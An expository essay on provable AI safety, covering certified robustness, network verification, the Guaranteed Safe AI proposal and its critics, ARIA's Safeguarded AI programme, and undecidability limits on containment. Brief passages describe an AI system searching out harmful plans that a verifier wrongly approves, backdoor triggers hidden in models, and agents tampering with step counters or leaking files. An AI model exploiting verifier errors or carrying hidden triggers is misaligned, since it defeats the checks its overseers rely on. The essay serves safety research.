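A proof is the strongest evidence a safety case could contain. Researchers have already proved some properties of trained networks, a few without any theory of how training works, but these proofs cover very little of a network's behavior. A mature theory might allow proofs to cover much more of that behavior, or it might show that this is impossible.

### A guarantee made out of noise

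Most defences against doctored pictures are supported by tests, and many later failed against better attacks. *Randomised smoothing* is supported by a theorem, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every brightness value in each copy, has a network label them all, and returns the most common label.

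Let s be the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every change to the picture smaller than

$$r=\frac{s}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a normally distributed quantity is less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean 90 per cent of the time. If s is 0.5 and the network labels 90 per cent of the copies "dog" and 10 per cent "cat", r is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. Researchers call r the certified radius. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each brightness value.

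The noisy copies form a cloud around the original picture, and moving the picture moves the whole cloud. The worst case is a network whose "dog" region ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction in which the attacker moves the picture. If 90 per cent of the cloud is on the dog side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, or 0.64 when the standard deviation is 0.5. The attacker has to move the picture that far to tie the vote, and the theorem shows that no other network with the same votes on the original picture would lose its majority after a smaller move.

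A change of 0.64 is small. If an attacker spread it evenly across the 150,528 brightness values in a standard test picture, each would change by only 0.0017, less than half a step on the usual 256-level scale. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' system classified 49 per cent of pictures correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5.

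Nobody can calculate p_A exactly, so the system estimates it from a sample, and the statistical limits of testing apply here too. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p_A is at least 0.99993 with 99.9 per cent confidence. With s at 0.5, the radius is then about 1.9. Getting the same label on a million copies would raise it only to about 2.2.

The smoothing theorem holds for any network, however little people understand it. So the lack of a predictive theory doesn't rule out every guarantee, and the weakest conclusion of the persistence argument has to be about a system's behaviour as a whole. Smoothing guarantees only that one answer will not change, even if that answer is wrong.

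### Proofs about the network itself

Other researchers use formal verification, which analyses the network's own arithmetic. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive number unchanged (the unit is "on") and turn a negative one into 0 (the unit is "off"). For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is a linear formula that a computer can check. But 300 units can have up to 2^300 patterns, or about 10^90. In the worst case, every known exact method takes time that grows exponentially with the number of units.

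Guy Katz and colleagues nevertheless verified networks of that size in 2017. The networks were part of a prototype system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to avoid others. One property they checked was that a network must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The team proved this for most of the networks, covering every combination of distance, angle and speed in the specified range, including combinations nobody had tested.

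Newer tools save time by tracking ranges instead of exact values. Suppose an input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two units each pass it on, and the output is the first minus the second. The true output is always 0, but a tool that tracks only each unit's range can only establish that the output lies between −0.2 and 0.2. It may therefore fail to prove that a safe network is safe, but it will not certify an unsafe one. Splitting the input range in half and checking each half separately halves the error in this example and doubles the work.

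With such shortcuts, verification now handles some image networks with millions of weights. In 2022 the annual contest for verification tools included questions about VGG-16, which has 138 million weights, and the tools could answer some of them. Several questions allowed changes to only a single pixel. Language models can have more than a thousand times as many weights as VGG-16.

Besides size, another obstacle is stating precisely what to prove. The aircraft networks take five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so engineers can describe a dangerous situation in terms of those inputs. Nobody can write down which combinations of an image's 150,528 brightness values show a child stepping into the road. Researchers therefore usually prove something they can state precisely, which is that the label stays the same when the pixels change slightly. Each proof covers only one picture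 and slight variations of it, so it doesn't apply to the same street in the rain. It also doesn't guarantee that a car that recognises the child will brake in time.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

A more ambitious programme would prove claims about an AI system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The paper's 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

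One of their examples is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA, which could go into a medicine or a weapon. Such a system would need the following steps:

1. Scientists build a *world model*, a mathematical description of how a DNA sequence can affect health.
2. People agree on a *safety specification*, for instance that the machine may make a sequence only if the probability of its causing serious harm is below a stated limit.
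3. The *verifier* tries to prove that a particular sequence meets the specification, according to the world model.
4. If it succeeds, the machine makes the DNA. If it fails, the order waits or goes to a person.

The AI system can be as opaque as any other trained network, because its output has to pass the verifier. Nobody has to prove anything about billions of weights. Each component can also vary in strength.

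| Component | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that experts have checked in full |
| Safety specification | A rule in ordinary language that an AI system interprets | Formal rules whose every part people have checked |
| Verifier | A standard set of tests | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure |

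Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the most dangerous systems will need the strong versions, because testing cannot rule out that a system behaves well only during tests. They also cite the history of bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s. A deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Better steel and inspection presumably helped too, but the example usefully balances that of aviation, where no such breakthrough in theory explains the improvement.

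Proofs would also be useful politically. A country that can check a rival's proof itself does not need to trust the rival's engineers. Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University, makes a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, proposing that China and the United States build technical means of checking AI systems without waiting for political trust. Dong also says verifiable safety is still at an early stage.

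### When the world model is wrong

The main objection is that people can prove things only about symbols. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal methods to show that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults. They proved nothing about the landing itself, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions. A proof might not have saved Mars Polar Lander, because its software did what its designers had specified.

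Dickson thinks DNA screening is far harder. To predict precisely what a new virus would do, scientists would have to simulate it inside a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the same proposals, Hatfield-Dodds says they would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

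A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that checking a narrower claim doesn't require simulating a body. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, and comparing an order with a list is easy. But the guarantee would then cover only the listed pathogens, and not a new virus that an AI system had helped to design, which is the case that worries people most. A customer might also order a listed virus in short pieces from several companies, and the proof would not rule this out unless the world model included the other companies. Dickson's criticism is therefore fair against the broad version of the example, which covers anything that could seriously damage health, but much weaker against the narrow one.

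He also says that advocates hope for failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe replied on the same forum that the specification can itself be a probability, so the method needs only a limit on the risk. This is right, and a proved limit of one in a billion would be extremely valuable. The difficulty is that the limit can be no more trustworthy than the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues show this with a simple case. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

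$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

With ε at one in a thousand, this is 90 per cent for 100 steps and 37 per cent for 1,000.

Even that may be optimistic, because a capable system can search for harmful plans that the verifier wrongly approves. Suppose the verifier wrongly approves one harmful sequence in a million. A careless customer will almost never submit one, but an AI system that generates ten million harmful sequences and keeps those the verifier approves will end up with about ten. So a small average error in a world model doesn't guarantee safety if a system is searching for the errors.

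Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker but more accurate. Second, if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The third reply is the best. The second proves less than they need, since an AI system might learn an accurate model that people cannot read, or do great damage with an inaccurate one.

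People are especially hard to model. Worden, who also wants a provable barrier around neural networks, says its world model must include social life and people's states of mind, because much of the harm an AI system does will happen through them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that a system is safe however people might behave. This works for a locked door, which stays shut whatever the person outside does, but not for a chatbot, because somebody could react to almost any message by doing something terrible, and the verifier would have to reject nearly every message. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of the paper's authors, asked how anyone could write a specification that stops an AI system from exploiting human psychology, and nobody has a good answer yet.

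Even a system with a proved guarantee needs monitoring in use, because the proof depends on assumptions that may not hold. Another commenter there overlooked this, and liked the idea of monitoring but thought a real guarantee would make it pointless. A proof about a self-driving car may assume that the road is dry, and a monitor can detect that it isn't. The car can't just switch itself off at 70 miles an hour, so Dalrymple and colleagues would also give it a simpler backup controller that brings it safely to a stop.

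### Starting with software

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run since 2024. The original plan was partly to train specialised AI systems to work with world models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, says he cancelled that part because general-purpose models had improved so quickly that he expected many of the necessary skills to appear without ARIA's help.

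The programme moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs, according to *Safeguarded AI*, the new plan that Ammann published as director in May 2026. The original plan had also aimed at an international consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". Ammann writes that a timely consensus has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, although power grids and medical devices remain on its list. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the connections of power stations and water systems. By May 2026, Ammann writes, the programme had allocated all its money for tools but still had some left for applications. The call for proposals on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page has a new round every quarter and will fund a small number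 of further projects.

Software is a sensible place to begin because programs are already made of symbols, so Dickson's objection has less force. The seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, has a proof that its code does what its specification requires. In a project for DARPA, the US defence research agency, skilled attackers failed to break verified components of this kind, even on a helicopter that carried people. But Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that the proof had taken about 20 person-years, including work on the tools, for 8,700 lines of C code. If AI systems can do most of that work, verified software could become much more common.

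A small program called a proof checker tests each step of a proof against the rules of logic, so a person does not have to trust the AI system that wrote it. A false step fails however persuasive it looks. An AI system can learn to pass a set of test cases by cheating, but a proof has to cover all cases.

People still have to trust the specification. If the specification for a list-sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a proof of that would be valid. The specification also has to require that the output contain every item from the input. Ammann expects that, as AI systems take over the proofs, people will have to shift their attention to specifications and assumptions. Some assumptions concern the hardware, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting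 the physical properties of chips.

### Zhang's hybrid proposal

Pairing a neural network that writes proofs with a checker that applies fixed rules combines learning with symbols, an approach that Zhang, Zhu and Su proposed in 2020. They describe two ways of doing it.

The first approach imitates the brain. One part of the machine perceives, using long lists of numbers taken from images and sounds, and another part reasons, using symbols such as "dog". Current networks recognise dogs by fragments of texture and shape that have no meaning on their own. Zhang and colleagues want to use knowledge to guide the perceiving part towards meaningful pieces, such as legs, a head and a tail, which it can assemble into a dog and pass on as a symbol. The symbol would then get its meaning from what the machine had perceived rather than from a programmer. They think such a machine would be explainable,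 because it could list the parts it had found, and robust, because adding a faint pattern to a picture of a mountain would not make the machine detect legs.

The second way represents everything, including words, as lists of numbers, which computers process very fast. Developers add knowledge through training. Converting words into numbers loses some meaning. A system that Zhang's group built to answer multiple-choice questions about a textbook's pictures and text did only slightly better than guessing.

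Zhang and colleagues call both routes uncertain, because scientists know too little about the brain to copy it and nobody can say how much deep learning will improve with better algorithms. They therefore recommend following both at once, with a "three-space" model in which information passes up from perception to symbols and back down. Their early results for the first route were modest. One network learned to respond to the outlines of whole faces, cars, elephants and birds, but only from pictures with plain backgrounds, and it did not learn their parts.

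The second route has since gone much further than that textbook system suggested, and today's systems also use symbols. AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean, a formal language with its own checker. The network proposes steps, the checker accepts or rejects them, and the network learns from the result. Ordinary agents work in a similar but looser way when they use calculators, databases and programming languages.

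These systems broadly resemble Zhang's proposal. They combine knowledge that people have written down with skills learned from data, and each makes up for a weakness in the other. But the symbols are outside the network, whose workings nobody can yet explain and whose own concepts are no more robust than before. For example, an agent can get the right total from a calculator and still enter it on the wrong customer's invoice. People can check the work of these systems in a few fields, but they do not yet have the understandable machine Zhang hoped for.

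Checking may be enough for safety when people can state exactly what they want. It can't help with a request such as "reply kindly to this complaint", because no checker exists for it. Zhang's more demanding version would still be worth having for such requests, but nobody has shown that it can be built or that it would be as robust as he expects.

### What no checker can do

Some limits would remain even with a perfect theory of neural networks. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code, then stops if the prediction is "runs forever" and runs forever if the prediction is "stops". Either prediction would be wrong, so the predictor cannot exist.

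Henry Gordon Rice extended this in 1953 to almost every question about what programs do. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for all programs, whether their behaviour has a given property, unless every program has it or none does. For example, no program can always tell whether another program deletes the evidence. For any program P, a programmer can write a new one that runs P in a sealed simulation and deletes the evidence if P ever stops. A program that could always tell whether these new programs delete the evidence could therefore tell whether any program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

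Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). They imagine a containment program that lets a superintelligent machine run only if it will not harm people. Since the machine can run any program, it could run one that carries out an arbitrary computation and then does harm. To determine whether the harm will happen, the containment program would have to determine whether the computation ever stops. They conclude that no containment program can always give the right answer.

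The proof is correct, but the title overstates the result. Turing and Rice showed that no checker can give the right answer for *every* program. People can still use one that sometimes answers "don't know", provided they run only the programs it approves. The Linux operating system, for example, accepts certain small programs into its core only after a checker establishes that they will finish and will not access memory they shouldn't. The checker rejects some harmless programs because it cannot verify them, and programmers rewrite these in a simpler form.

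Engineers have long designed things to be easy to reason about. Worden gives the example of the steam locomotive, which is complicated but almost never leaves its rails, so a safety case for it can ignore how it would behave in a field or on a beach. Similarly, a programmer can avoid open-ended loops and repeat a step exactly 1,000 times, which makes it clear that the program will stop.

Undecidability is also less of an obstacle for neural networks than for programs in general. A network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation and can accept only a finite number of inputs, so in principle a computer could try them all. In practice this is impossible, because a text of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10^4,699 forms. For these networks, the amount of computation that checking requires is a far greater obstacle than Rice's theorem. An agent that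 can write programs and run them without limit is closer to the machines that Turing's and Rice's results describe.

### Machines built to halt

Gabriel Melo and colleagues start from Rice's theorem and reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They agree that nobody can test an arbitrary AI model for alignment, meaning that its outputs satisfy some standard of good behaviour. But developers could build an unlimited number of models from a small set of provably aligned operations, and each model would come with a proof of its alignment. They therefore argue that developers should design alignment into a system instead of trying to add it to a finished model.

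They also want every system to reach a final state after a finite number of steps. The simplest way to ensure this is a counter outside the network that stops an agent after, say, 10,000 steps. This works without any knowledge of the network, as long as the agent cannot tamper with the counter. The part of Alfonseca's argument that depends on computations that may never end then no longer applies.

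An agent that stops after 10,000 steps can still do a great deal of harm before then. Building a safe agent from safe operations is also hard, because operations that are harmless separately can be harmful together. For example, an agent that reads a confidential file and then sends an email can leak the file. The designers need a property that holds for every combination of operations, such as "nothing from a confidential file ever leaves the company". For a language model, nobody knows what the safe operations would be. Melo and colleagues show that undecidability does not rule out provably aligned systems, but not that such systems could do what people now use language models for.

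Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and generally intelligent if it always matches or exceeds human ability.

Turing's trick gives an idea of why. Suppose a program asks an AI system, "Will this program print the word *done*?" It prints the word if the answer is "no", and prints nothing if the answer is "yes" or "I don't know". Both "yes" and "no" would be false, so a system that never makes a false claim has to reply "I don't know". A person who trusts the system can work this out and correctly conclude that the program will print nothing, so she can answer a question that the system could not.

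The theorem is sound, but one could write a program that does the same thing to her. If an AI system is weaker than people only on puzzles about itself, that matters little in practice. The result does show that developers can't guarantee a system is both always at least as capable as a person and never wrong, so they have to settle for a weaker guarantee.

### Two ways for a theory to mature

Steam engines again offer a precedent. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that there is a limit to how much work an engine of any design can get from heat. In modern terms, an engine that takes in heat at 180 °C and gives off the rest at 20 °C can turn at most about 35 per cent of that heat into work. The theory that grew out of his work showed engineers that they could stop looking for a perfect engine, and that higher temperatures would do more good than cleverer mechanisms.

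A theory of AI could have the same effect. Dalrymple and colleagues mention work showing that whoever trains a model can hide a trigger in it that makes it misbehave, and can make that trigger as hard to find as a strong code is to break. If that is right, no practical inspection can guarantee that a model from an untrusted supplier is free of such triggers, and better theory will not change this. Buyers can only learn from the theory that they should demand control over the training or keep the model away from anything important.

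The theory could therefore mature in two ways. It may supply the guarantees people want, at least for systems that engineers design with proof in mind. Or it may show which guarantees are impossible, and people will then have to give up some uses of AI or limit the damage that failures can do.
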